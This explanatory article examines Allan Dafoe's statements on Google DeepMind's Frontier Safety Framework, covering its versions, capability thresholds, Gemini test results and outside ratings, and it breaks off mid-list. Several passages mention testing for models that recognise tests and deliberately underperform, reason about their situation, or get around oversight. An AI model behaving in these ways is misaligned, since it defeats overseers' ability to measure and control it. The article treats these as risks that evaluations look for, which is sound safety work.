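# Allan Dafoe's public account of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

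## Allan Dafoe, the framework and the public record

Allan Dafoe is a political scientist who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, the part of Google that builds the Gemini models. Frontier models are large general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced the company's protocol for detecting and mitigating severe risks from these models, such as a model helping someone carry out a biological attack or a damaging cyberattack. Dafoe later discussed the framework in a long podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable* (2025).

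Dafoe's account makes three main claims: that tests can reveal a dangerous capability in time to act on it, that the framework is more than empty talk, and that common standards and law should replace each company's own rules. How reliable these claims are depends partly on whose words they are and which version of the framework they describe.

### From academic research to DeepMind

Dafoe's academic work began with technological determinism, the idea that technology drives social change more than people's choices do. He told Rob Wiblin, the host at 80,000 Hours, that he started his doctorate at Cornell in a department that treated the idea as a straw man. Scholars there studied how particular people made particular decisions. Dafoe wanted to explain large patterns, such as the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, and he attributed them to competition. A group can ignore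 a new technology until a rival uses it to gain a military or economic edge, but then it must adopt the technology or lose out. This argument gives reason to doubt that one company's restraint can achieve much alone, which is consistent with Dafoe's later case for common standards.

At Yale, Dafoe turned to research on peace between great powers. According to his Oxford Martin School profile, *Allan Dafoe*, this work covered the causes of peace among liberal states, reputation and honour as motives for war, and statistical methods for establishing cause and effect. He later became founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group that began at the University of Oxford and is now an independent non-profit. He also helped found the Cooperative AI Foundation, which works on AI systems that cooperate well.

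Dafoe left GovAI for DeepMind in about 2021, having already informally advised two of its leaders, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive, and Shane Legg, a cofounder. He told Wiblin that an adviser inside the company better understands the decisions its leaders face and can reach more of the people who make them. This reflected his view that at pivotal moments in history a great deal depends on who is present and what ideas they bring. His second reason was that decision makers with the right character are worth strengthening, and he rated both men highly for their wisdom and their concern with safety. He was assessing his employers, though he had advised them before he worked for them.

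Pichai and Hassabis (2026), in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, announced on 5 August 2026 that Hassabis was giving up the title of chief executive to become chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, described the change as formalizing a retreat from day-to-day management. Dafoe had also spoken of advising many other decision makers, so the argument for being inside the company still holds, though it now depends less on Hassabis.

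In the interview Dafoe divided the work of his team into three "pillars":

- *Frontier safety* covers dangerous capability evaluations, which are tests of whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm. The same group forecasts when such capabilities will arrive and thinks about how to manage the risk. Dafoe traced the Frontier Safety Framework to this work.
- *Frontier governance* gives advice on norms, policies, regulations and institutions, with an eye to safety.
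- *Frontier planning* looks further ahead, to what more powerful AI might bring, and advises Google DeepMind, Google and society at large.

The team had a wide remit but was, in Dafoe's words, "quite small". It relied on partners elsewhere in the company, including the technical safety, policy and responsibility teams. Some of that arrangement may have changed. According to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026), Google planned to move a responsibility team of roughly 90 people from DeepMind to its global affairs organization in early September 2026. That organization is closer to the company's lobbying, and some insiders feared that the team would lose independence and become worse at spotting risks in new models.

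### What a company safety framework is

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* uses the term for a protocol that a leading AI company adopts to keep the risks of developing and deploying its most advanced models at an acceptable level. The first pilot came in September 2023, and METR later counted twelve developers with published policies. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind was the third frontier company to adopt one, according to an outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

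Such policies work largely through what Wiblin, following a recent usage, called if-then commitments, in which the company commits to having safeguard Y in place if a model can do X. They are attractive because people who disagree about when or whether X will arrive can still agree on what should happen if it does.

Dragan and colleagues described three steps. Researchers first trace the paths by which a model could contribute to severe harm in some field and identify the minimum ability it would need to play a part. That minimum is a Critical Capability Level, or CCL. The company then periodically tests its models with early-warning evaluations, which are meant to raise an alert before a model reaches the CCL. After an alert, the company applies a mitigation plan. Security mitigations guard against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, while deployment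 mitigations guard against misuse of a model that people can already use.

In cybersecurity, for example, the company would have to decide how much help to an attacker makes severe harm possible, build tests that a model would start to pass somewhat before that point, and have protections ready when it does. The 2024 version also covered biosecurity, autonomy (a model acting on its own) and machine learning research, where the worry is that AI could speed up its own development until no one could manage it.

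Dragan and colleagues called the framework exploratory. They wrote that models at the time did not yet pose the risks it addressed, and that the company aimed to implement the framework fully by early 2025.

### Four versions and their signatories

Google has published four versions of the framework in 23 months. By Wiblin's count the first ran to six pages; the latest has 20.

| Version | Date | Signatories of the announcement | Credit to Dafoe | Main change |
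|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | Anca Dragan, Helen King, Allan Dafoe | Co-author of the post | First CCLs, in four domains |
| 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | None | One of nine leaders in the closing credits | A recommended security level for each CCL |
| 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | Four Flynn, Helen King, Anca Dragan | None | A CCL for harmful manipulation |
| 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | No new byline; a note added to the post on 3.0 | None | Tracked Capability Levels, set below the CCLs |

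Version 3.1 appears to be the current one. Rijo (2026) reported in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* that it was still the newest edition on Google DeepMind's site on 23 September 2026. The following month, Google assessed its new model against both CCLs and Tracked Capability Levels, the structure of version 3.1, in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

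Dafoe's name becomes less prominent from one announcement to the next. In 2024 he was one of three authors. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) has no byline, but it credits five people with developing the update: Lewis Ho, Celine Smith, Claudia van der Salm, Joslyn Barnhart and Rohin Shah. They worked "under the leadership of" nine others, including Dafoe, Dragan, King and Hassabis, and the company thanked 33 more people for substantial contributions. Dafoe is listed first among the nine, but the order is very nearly alphabetical by first name, so it doesn't indicate rank.

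*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced version 3.0 without mentioning Dafoe. Little can be inferred from the omission, because the post lists no contributors and a byline is poor evidence of who did the work inside a large company. But from September 2025 on, Google's announcements of the framework are not Dafoe's words, even in part. Neither is *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), the company's October 2026 post on the safety of its next major model. Of the three people who signed the 2024 announcement, Dragan has remained the most regular public signatory.

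### What Dafoe has said, and when

Apart from posts on X, Dafoe's own public statements on the framework consist of the 2024 announcement, which he wrote with two colleagues, and the 80,000 Hours interview. The interview is the only entry on frontier safety in the list of recorded talks on his personal website, where the dated talks are all from 2017 to 2019, before he joined DeepMind. The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Agency over AI?* is a rebroadcast of the same interview. Wiblin described Dafoe as heavily involved in a 2024 technical paper, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, but it has many authors and is more about the tests than the rules built on them.

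Dafoe's colleagues answered journalists' questions about the framework. For *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025), an article on version 2.0, Semafor interviewed Tom Lue, Google DeepMind's general counsel and head of governance, and Helen King, its senior director of responsibility. Lue argued that evaluations and mitigations had to change because models were gaining ability from extra computation at the time of use and because AI agents were on the way. King suggested that models which write out their reasoning might give more insight into how they work. Dafoe may well agree with both, but their remarks are not part of his own account.

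Dafoe's interview with Wiblin came out on 14 February 2025, ten days after version 2.0 of the framework, but references in the conversation show that it was recorded in October or November 2024. Everything Dafoe said in it about the framework therefore concerns version 1.0. He mentioned the Nobel Prizes for work connected with AI, which the Swedish academy announced in early October 2024, and spoke of meetings of the government AI safety institutes that were due in November. Wiblin called the framework "just six pages" and described it as a promise to write a full set of if-then commitments "next year". He also thought that Gemini 1.5 was the current model.

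The interview predates version 2.0 of the framework, so it limits what anyone can attribute to Dafoe. That version introduced a rule that a company body must approve a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptably low, before general release of a model that reaches a CCL for misuse. It also introduced a first approach to models that might deliberately undermine human control. Dafoe helped lead the update, so he presumably supported it, but he does not defend either measure in the interview. He also does not discuss the manipulation threshold or the Tracked Capability Levels, which came later still. Events in 2026 can support or undercut what he said about testing or the seriousness of Google's intentions, but they cannot show that he was wrong about later versions of the framework, which he was not discussing.

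Even in the interview, Dafoe spent little time on the framework. The recording lasts two hours and 44 minutes, and the chapter on the framework is under four minutes long. He returned to the subject in a nine-minute chapter on regulation, but much of that chapter was about the falling cost of training models and the release of model weights. He discussed the tests for longer, a little under half an hour.

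At one hour and 48 minutes, Wiblin said that Dafoe had so far been speaking "in a personal capacity" and proposed to talk to him for a while "as a DeepMind employee". All of the discussion of testing and the framework comes after that point.

The line is only a rough guide, though. Dafoe's description of the team and his praise for Hassabis and Legg come near the start, on the personal side. A passage on structural risks falls on the other side. These are harms that arise from the conditions under which people use a technology, such as rivalry between states. Dafoe published that idea with Remco Zwetsloot in 2019, while still an academic.

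Dafoe's own phrasing is often a better clue to whether he is speaking for the company or himself. He gave his view on outside oversight as the perspective of "Google DeepMind and Google", which makes it a company position. He used "I think" or "I don't think" for other judgements, including that the framework is not cheap talk. At least once he mixed the two, saying "Speaking for Google, I was very impressed" about how the company had followed up its earlier promises to the White House.

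## How the framework is meant to detect dangerous capabilities in time

To detect dangerous capabilities, the framework starts with a way of causing severe harm and works back to a test. For instance, people with little expertise can already break into poorly protected organizations, but they must do much of the work themselves. A model that did the whole job would make such attacks take much less effort and let one person launch large numbers of them. Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* therefore includes a Critical Capability Level (CCL) for a model "capable of fully automating opportunistic cyberattacks on organizations with a limited security posture".

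The document lists seven CCLs in four domains:

- *Autonomy*: a model that can acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware.
- *Biosecurity*: a model that gives a non-expert significant help in developing a known biological threat, or an expert significant help in developing a new one.
- *Cybersecurity*: a model that automates simple attacks, as above, or that enables an amateur to carry out a severe one, such as disrupting national infrastructure.
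- *Machine learning research*: a model that could greatly speed up work at a leading laboratory, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress, or that could automate the whole process at a fraction of the cost of human labour.

### Testing ahead of the threshold

Early-warning evaluations give useful notice only if the company runs them often enough. Google DeepMind aimed to run them every time effective compute rose sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a model after its main training. Effective compute is a single measure that combines a model's size, training data and computing power with progress in algorithms. The company roughly estimated that a sixfold rise corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times larger.

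As an invented example, suppose a model would reach a CCL at 60 units of effective compute. The company must make its tests easy enough for a model to pass from 10 units onwards, a sixth of that amount. If it tests at 4 units, the model fails. At the next test, at 24 units, the model passes, which warns the company well before the CCL is reached. Because the company tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute, at least one test will fall between 10 and 60 units, whatever the exact schedule.

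The scheme works only if the company can judge in advance what a model will be able to do at a sixth of the dangerous level. Dafoe's remarks to 80,000 Hours suggest that this is hard. Laboratories can predict very precisely how more computing power will improve a model's next-word predictions, but they have done much less to predict its performance on complex tasks in biology or hacking. Dafoe called research on "observational scaling laws" promising and wanted much more of it. This research uses existing models' results on such tasks to estimate how later models will do.

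In version 2.0 Google DeepMind replaced the numerical schedule with an intention to test its most powerful models "regularly", along with any model that might show an exceptional jump in ability. By November 2025, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the company was running the tests for the first external deployment of a new frontier model and assessing later versions again if they had meaningful new capabilities. Tying tests to releases is easier to administer, but the company no longer states the size of the gap between tests, so outsiders cannot work out whether the safety margin is wide enough to cover it.

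### How the thresholds changed

Version 3.0 added a CCL for harmful manipulation, the ability to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Flynn and colleagues also described a fuller risk assessment, in which the company identifies risks, analyses a model's capabilities as a whole and decides explicitly whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

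The same update changed what a CCL measures. The cyber CCLs of version 1.0 described things a model could do. Under version 3.0, a model reaches the cyber CCL if it gives attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is closer to what people care about, but nobody can observe it in a laboratory. To estimate it, Google DeepMind studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years. It asked experts what each stage of an attack had cost and how much of it AI might automate.

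Version 3.1 introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which Flynn and colleagues presented as a way to spot less extreme risks sooner. A TCL differs from an alert threshold, which is a test result warning that a CCL may be near. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a model at a TCL already poses a significant risk, and reaching one triggers assessment and mitigation in proportion to that risk. Version 3.1 has a TCL for stealth and situational awareness, which covers a model's ability to get around oversight and to work out relevant facts about its own deployment. Version 3.0 had covered these abilities with exploratory CCLs.

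### The tests of Gemini 1.0

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, a 2024 paper that Dafoe co-wrote, describes early tests of this kind. The researchers tested Gemini 1.0 in four areas and left biological threats for separate work. Some tests ran automatically, but most of those on persuasion and deception used human subjects. One tested whether the model could get someone to click a link that in real life might lead to a virus.

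Dafoe told Wiblin that the model scored 3 out of 5 for persuasion and 2 for self-proliferation, which covers the tasks a model would need to do to start new copies of itself. It scored between 1 and 2 for both cybersecurity and self-reasoning. He called the five-point scale "very subjective", though the results behind it were more quantitative.

One of the self-reasoning tests gives the model questions about two historical events, one from before its training data ended and one from after, and allows it a single search. If the data end in December 2023 and the questions concern a storm in 2019 and another in 2024, the model should answer the first question from memory and use its search for the second. To do that, it has to identify roughly when its data end, infer that the second storm came later, and conclude that it only needs to look up that one.

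In some versions, the researchers told the model when its data ended and when the events took place. A model that succeeds only with this help can reason about what it is missing but knows too little about itself. A model choosing at random between the two events would be right half the time, so a single correct answer is weak evidence of the skill. Working out facts about its own situation can be harmless, but a model that can do this might also find ways around the people overseeing it. Dafoe said Gemini 1.0 did "not very well" on self-reasoning.

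The researchers also hired professional forecasters from the Swift Centre, who had a record of giving accurate probabilities, to predict when models would reach particular scores. Dafoe thought the forecasts were reasonable and hoped all future work would include something similar until someone showed that it did not help. Forecasts could give years of notice, before there was a model to test.

### What a low score can show

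Wiblin was surprised that a model good at programming had done so badly at hacking. Dafoe answered partly by citing Project Naptime, in which a Google security group called Project Zero gave language models an interactive environment, tools and room to reason. The models then performed far better on cyber tasks. Gemini 1.0's low score may therefore reflect how the researchers set up the test as well as the model's ability.

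This possibility bears directly on Dafoe's case for relying on tests, which comes down to three premises:

1. Evaluators can measure the most that a model is able to do in a risky domain.
2. Severe harm in that domain requires at least a certain level of ability.
3. The most that this model can do falls short of that level.

If a model scores low on a test for a dangerous capability, it follows that the model is safe in that respect. But a low score for hacking doesn't show whether the model is dangerous in biology, and no test of a single model can detect structural risks.

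The first premise is the hardest to establish. Passing a test proves that a model can do something, but failing may only mean that the evaluators did not find the right way to ask. Test results therefore give a lower limit on ability, while the argument needs an upper limit. Elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability, is meant to close this gap. Version 1.0 set a high standard by including in a model's capabilities anything that people could add through reasonably foreseeable fine-tuning or scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and a way to work through a task). But it also listed better elicitation under future work.

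Dafoe said that it can take months of experiments for a model's full capability to emerge. His example was OpenAI's o1, which he understood to be an older model with new fine-tuning and scaffolding. It did much better than before on a number of tasks. A company that tested only after training a new foundation model would miss such a jump. The three-month interval for fine-tuning in version 1.0 would help to catch it, but only when the company itself made the improvement, and outsiders can also build better scaffolding around a model after its release.

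With both Naptime and o1, people had not yet given a model enough help. A model might also recognize a test and deliberately do badly, in which case better tools would not reveal its full ability. Google considered this possibility in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks from Gemini 4 Argon, under the heading of evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance.

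The second premise also has problems. In its Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind acknowledged that tests are often "highly uncertain proxies for actual harm", especially where an attacker would need practical laboratory skill. It therefore also considered early results from a randomized trial by Panoplia Laboratories, which compared novices who had help from language models with novices who had only the internet. Such trials test more directly than a quiz whether a model would help an attacker, but they are slow, and the results available for the Gemini 3 Pro assessment came from the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro.

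### When a test misses something

Wiblin objected that all frameworks of this type depend on the test being right. If it misses a dangerous ability, he argued, "the entire system falls apart". People usually respond by calling for several overlapping layers of defence, so he asked Dafoe what the other layers were.

Dafoe called this a very important observation and answered mainly by describing staged release. Google first uses a model internally, then gives it to a small number of trusted testers, then to larger groups, and finally to everyone. Because Google keeps the weights private even after general release, it can still add guardrails, monitor use or change the model if someone discovers a dangerous ability. It could not do this for copies of a model whose weights it had published.

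He also proposed watching how people use models in practice, which he called "evals in the wild". For example, researchers could see whether cybersecurity companies choose to spend time and money on Gemini, and how much it helps them. This evidence comes from real work rather than a simulation, but by the time anyone sees an effect, Dafoe said, the model may have had the ability for months. He suggested studying early adopters to shorten the delay.

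If testing misses a dangerous capability, staged release works well when the harm is slow and someone notices it. It is less effective against fast or irreversible harm, because withdrawing a model doesn't take back instructions that a user has already copied. It also offers little protection if someone steals the weights, because the thief can remove the safeguards and keep the model permanently, as anyone could if Google had published the weights.

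Version 1.0 guards against theft of model weights with five levels of security, ranging from ordinary industry practice to systems in which people generally cannot access the weights. The company uses its tests to judge which CCLs a model is approaching, and sets the level of security accordingly. If the tests miss a dangerous ability, the company may also protect the weights too weakly. Testing and security can therefore fail together, which overlapping defences are supposed to prevent.

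Internal use is the first stage of the release process, so the later stages cannot protect against what happens there. A model that sped up AI research could have its main effect inside the company before any outside tester saw it. Version 1.0 mentioned monitoring of internal use only at its two highest levels of deployment mitigation. In version 3.0, Google extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that reach the advanced CCLs for machine learning research. This closes part of the gap, but again only for models that the tests have identified.

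### Results from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 4

Although Dragan and colleagues had placed these risks "beyond the reach of present-day models", Dafoe singled out cybersecurity in the interview as a domain to watch. He said he could imagine "quite significant capabilities" in six, 12 or 18 months, or between spring 2025 and spring 2026.

The first alert came at the early end of that range. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, initially without its safety report, as Fortune (2025) reported. It was the first Gemini model to reach the alert threshold for cybersecurity. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, whose *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) carries the date 1 August, reached the thresholds for both cyber and CBRN risks. The Gemini 3 Pro report gives the company's findings on all three models:

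| Model | Date | Cybersecurity | CBRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Alert threshold reached, CCL not reached | Alert threshold not reached |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | Alert threshold reached, CCL not reached | Alert threshold reached; CCL not ruled out at first, later judged not reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Alert threshold reached, CCL not reached | Revised alert threshold not reached |

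Gemini 3 Pro also stayed below the alert thresholds for manipulation and machine learning research. Google DeepMind published the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* in February 2026. According to the document archive ConductAtlas, Gemini 3.1 Pro, like Gemini 3 Pro, was above the alert threshold for cyber but below the CCL.

Dafoe's loose forecast held up well. The cyber result for Gemini 3 Pro rests on 12 hard challenges, each testing a single skill such as writing an exploit for a known vulnerability. Gemini 2.5 models solved six, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 about a year after the interview. The evaluators allowed 10 to 200 attempts at each challenge and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded, which fits the aim of measuring the most a model can do.

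Because the old test was almost exhausted, the company turned to 13 new challenges that simulate complete, multi-stage attacks. Gemini 3 Pro finished none of them, and Google DeepMind took this preliminary result as confirmation that the model was below the CCL. The evidence is reasonable but incomplete. A score of zero does not show how far the model got, and the company itself regards partial automation as a way for AI to make attacks cheaper. However, outside testers found that the model still had more trouble with hard tasks than with easy ones, which supports the company's judgement.

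As planned under the framework, an alert came first, and no CCL was reached for at least 11 months afterwards. The margin was thin at the start, however, because Google had aimed to have the framework in place by early 2025, "well before these risks materialize", and a model it launched that March triggered the first alert. The alert's predictive value is also hard to judge because the company redefined the cyber CCL in September 2025, between the alert and the later verdicts.

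Changing the thresholds had a more visible effect on the CBRN results. Deep Think set off an alert and Gemini 3 Pro did not, although the newer model did better on LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, especially on its cloning problems. Scores on a virology troubleshooting test did not change significantly. Google DeepMind said the new threshold was better calibrated to real-world harm, and it kept its protections in place as a precaution. The explanation may well be right, since a model can know more biology without being more useful to an attacker, but the absence of an alert for Gemini 3 Pro is not evidence that the danger had fallen.

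In October 2026, Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research from Gemini 4 Argon, although the model was automating some parts of the work with people still involved. The release followed the stages Dafoe had described. Google withheld the model from the public on 30 September, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The first users were vetted cyber defenders, who got access without the usual guardrails, as Kovacs reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (2026). Kavukcuoglu announced general access on 13 October in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The restriction does not by itself show that Argon had reached the cyber CCL, because Google also applies protections below that level.

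Gemini 4 Carbon was also limited to vetted defenders when it launched at the end of October. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* that the model scored 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, which tests work with software vulnerabilities. Argon's restricted stage had lasted 13 days, which is short if a model's full capability can take months to emerge, as Dafoe said. But defenders working without guardrails should discover more in that time than ordinary users would.

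## Is the framework more than cheap talk?

Wiblin suggested to Dafoe that AI companies say they want binding legal limits but have not yet backed any particular law that would burden them much. Dafoe thought this too stark. He pointed to promises Google had made to governments and told 80,000 Hours that "the Frontier Safety Framework I don't think is cheap talk".

In game theory, cheap talk is a statement that someone can make or go back on without consequence. Even a sincere statement can be cheap talk. A company can believe that a risk is serious, say so publicly, and still be free to ignore the risk when a rival releases a better model.

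This matters for Dafoe's first reason, that the framework expresses how Google and Google DeepMind really see the risks. That answers a charge of insincerity, but a sincere statement can still be cheap talk. He also called the framework a form of "proto-regulation", a safety standard that "later could be significantly constraining the industry". He more or less conceded, with "later" and "could", that it didn't constrain anyone very much at the time.

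Dafoe's remaining ground was how Google had handled earlier promises. In July 2023 Google and six other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and public reporting. After Google signed, he recalled, people inside the company identified every commitment, spelled out what each one meant and made sure that someone was working on it. This is better evidence than the other two grounds, because a company that didn't intend to keep its word would be unlikely to spend staff time on such work. But it is one employee's recollection, and he described the effort more than the results. It also suggests that Google worked out in detail what it had promised only after promising it, so signing may have taken little effort even if the follow-up took more.

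Whether the framework is cheap talk depends on what its text requires, whether outsiders could see Google break it, and what consequences Google would face for breaking it.

### What the text requires

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) contains one sentence that comes close to a binding promise, so the early objection that it made no commitments at all goes slightly too far. If a model set off an alert before suitable protections were ready, the company "would put on hold" its deployment or further development, "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. The stated aim was that no model should reach a CCL without appropriate security, or be released to users without appropriate safeguards.

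The word "appropriate" was the problem. The document listed security levels that "may be applied" to a model's weights, called its deployment options "illustrative", and left matching these levels to the CCLs for future work. Someone who knew that a model had reached a biosecurity CCL could not have told from the text how well Google would protect it. The announcement that Dafoe co-signed made the commitment even looser. It said the mitigation plan should take into account "the overall balance of benefits and risks", so a sufficiently useful model might justify weaker protection.

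The next three versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Version 2.0 (2025), Version 3.0 (2025) and Version 3.1 (2026), are more specific about security and approval, and less specific about stopping.

| Version | Stopping work | Security of weights | Company approval | Role of rivals' safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | The company "would put on hold" work or add protocols | Levels that "may be applied" | No general rule | None stated |
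| 2.0 | A response plan "may involve" a hold | A recommended level for each CCL | Before general availability, for misuse CCLs | Can lower the recommended security |
| 3.0 | No explicit clause | The recommended level, or whatever the company judges adequate | Before external release; also before large internal deployments for machine learning research CCLs | Can lower the recommended security and count in favour of release |
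| 3.1 | No explicit clause | As in 3.0, with a higher level for misuse CCLs | Before external release; also before high-risk internal use for machine learning research and misalignment | As in 3.0 |

The approval rule is the firmest part of the later texts. In version 2.0, general release "takes place only after" approval of the safety case. Version 3.0 extends the rule from general availability to external deployment, so a company could no longer avoid it by calling a public release a preview. Version 2.0 also names three councils, including an AGI Safety Council, that might review the plan for responding to an alert. But versions 3.0 and 3.1 leave the decision on a safety case to "the appropriate governance function", a phrase that doesn't identify who decides.

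Security is harder to judge. From version 2.0 onwards, Google DeepMind used a scale developed by the research organization RAND, on which higher levels protect against more capable attackers. Google DeepMind recommended level 2 for models that reach the CCLs for cyberattacks or CBRN threats. For CBRN, it reasoned that the people who would gain most from such a model have few resources and so are unlikely to be able to steal it. For cyberattacks, it reasoned that better defences might offset some of the harm and that stronger security would slow innovation.

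When Google DeepMind had to choose a number, it chose level 2, which is low compared with version 1.0. In that version, the first step above ordinary industry practice already corresponded to roughly level 3 or higher. The choice did not break a promise, because Google DeepMind had never assigned that step to any capability.

Version 3.1 raises the recommendation to a new "Security Level 2+", meant to stop insiders and well-resourced criminals or other non-state groups. Possible measures include background checks, teams that look for insider threats, and 24-hour incident response. Google DeepMind accepts that states might want to steal a model that greatly helps with cyberattacks, but judges that a higher level is probably not worth the harm to innovation. Anyone who regards theft by a state as the main danger will find Level 2+ inadequate even if the company carries it out faithfully.

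It is also not entirely clear whom the security levels bind. Google DeepMind describes them as the minimum that "the field of frontier AI should apply", and adds that its own security may often be better. This reads more like a proposal for an industry standard than a promise by one company. For models that could fully automate AI research, the company recommends level 4 but stresses that the whole field must adopt it. It believes its recommendations will be "of limited social utility" unless everyone applies them. This wording fits Dafoe's idea of proto-regulation rather well, but it weakens the framework as a commitment by Google.

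### When rivals do less

The provisions on rival companies do the most to make the framework conditional. Version 2.0 allowed Google DeepMind to lower the recommended security if a model was not meaningfully different from widely available ones that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". Version 3.0 compares the model with public models that have weaker security, whether or not those models have demonstrably caused or contributed to such risks.

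Version 3.0 applies similar reasoning to model releases. If another company already offers an equally capable model with worse safeguards, Google's release probably adds little risk. This is a fair argument for a single decision, because someone looking for help with an attack would go to the less protected model anyway.

If every company applies this reasoning, though, the least careful one sets the standard. Suppose company A releases a capable model with poor safeguards. Company B notes that its own model adds little risk by comparison, and releases it with safeguards only slightly better than A's. Company C can now point to both models. Each decision looks defensible, but together they lower the standard for everyone. This is close to the competitive pressure that Dafoe studied as an academic.

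The conditions for accepting a risk changed too. Under version 3.0, Google would deem a model that had reached a CCL acceptable "if, for example", it met certain conditions on safeguards and security, so the company could have accepted a model on some other ground. Google tightened this in version 3.1 by dropping "for example". But it can still meet the security condition by reaching the recommended level, by otherwise judging its security adequate, or by deciding that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

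Version 3.1 also weakens the "then" half of the if-then commitment. Because the company cannot always foresee which protections a future model will need, it may decide on them only when the model reaches the threshold. This may be sensible engineering, but it means the company may be choosing protections while a finished product is waiting for release.

### How outsiders have rated it

Outside assessors disagree about whether the framework still contains a promise to stop. In the December 2025 edition of its comparison, METR looked for nine elements in each company's policy, including conditions for halting deployment and for halting development. It found all nine in version 3.0 of Google's framework and in the policies of five other companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and G42).

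Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, came to nearly the opposite view. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports that they found Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause, and called this "moving the goalposts". Anthropic had made its pledge depend on what competitors do. Google DeepMind and Meta had "voided those commitments entirely", a phrase quoted in Krishan's *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026).

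Much of the disagreement comes from the two sides counting different things. METR recorded whether an element was present, and version 3.0 does indirectly provide for a halt, because a release cannot go ahead if the company's reviewers reject its safety case. The institute's reviewers were looking for an explicit pledge to pause. They are right that the wording weakened from "would" to "may" and was then dropped. But "voided" exaggerates the loss, because version 1.0 already let the company add protocols instead of stopping.

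The same reviewers graded the companies as a whole. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), seven independent experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, using the American grade-point scale on which an A is worth 4. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the scores of the top three, which can be set beside those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025):

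| Company | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | C (2.01) |

Google DeepMind gained the most of the three over the year and remained third. Meta received a D+ in 2026, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The comparison over time is rough because the earlier edition used 30 indicators. The grades also cover far more than safety frameworks, including harms that have already occurred and how a company governs itself. Google DeepMind's C therefore doesn't mean its framework deserves a C, and the improvement doesn't show that version 3.1 is better than version 2.0.

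Some of the panel's judgements are open to question. Krishan reported its finding that none of the nine companies runs trials with human subjects to measure whether its models make it easier to cause real harm. Google DeepMind did take such a trial into account when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro, though an outside laboratory, Panoplia, ran the trial.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a member of GovAI, the research group Dafoe once directed, examines the framework itself more closely. It calls version 3.1 a meaningful improvement, mainly because the Tracked Capability Levels bring in safeguards before a risk becomes severe and Security Level 2+ takes insider threats seriously. It also welcomes Google's decision to keep a single framework, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a separate document to satisfy regulators.

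The criticisms are mostly about accountability. Google may consult outside experts "as needed", but does not say when it would do so or what it would show them, whereas Anthropic has promised external review of its risk reports under certain conditions. The section on governance is a single paragraph that neither names anyone who can block a release nor explains what happens when internal teams disagree. The complaints are fair, and the critic might be expected to sympathize with Dafoe's project.

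### Could an outsider see a breach?

The release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 is a useful case because the facts of the dispute over it were largely public. Google described the release as experimental and published a model card about three weeks later. In an open letter in August 2025, a group of UK parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments, in which companies had promised to publish safety frameworks and to be open about how they applied them. Google replied that it was honouring its public commitments.

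Three sets of promises were in play, and they lead to different verdicts:

- *The framework.* Version 2.0 was then in force. It does not promise a public report on each model. Google DeepMind wrote only that it would "aim to share information" with governments if a model reached a CCL and posed an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. A late model card did not break this.
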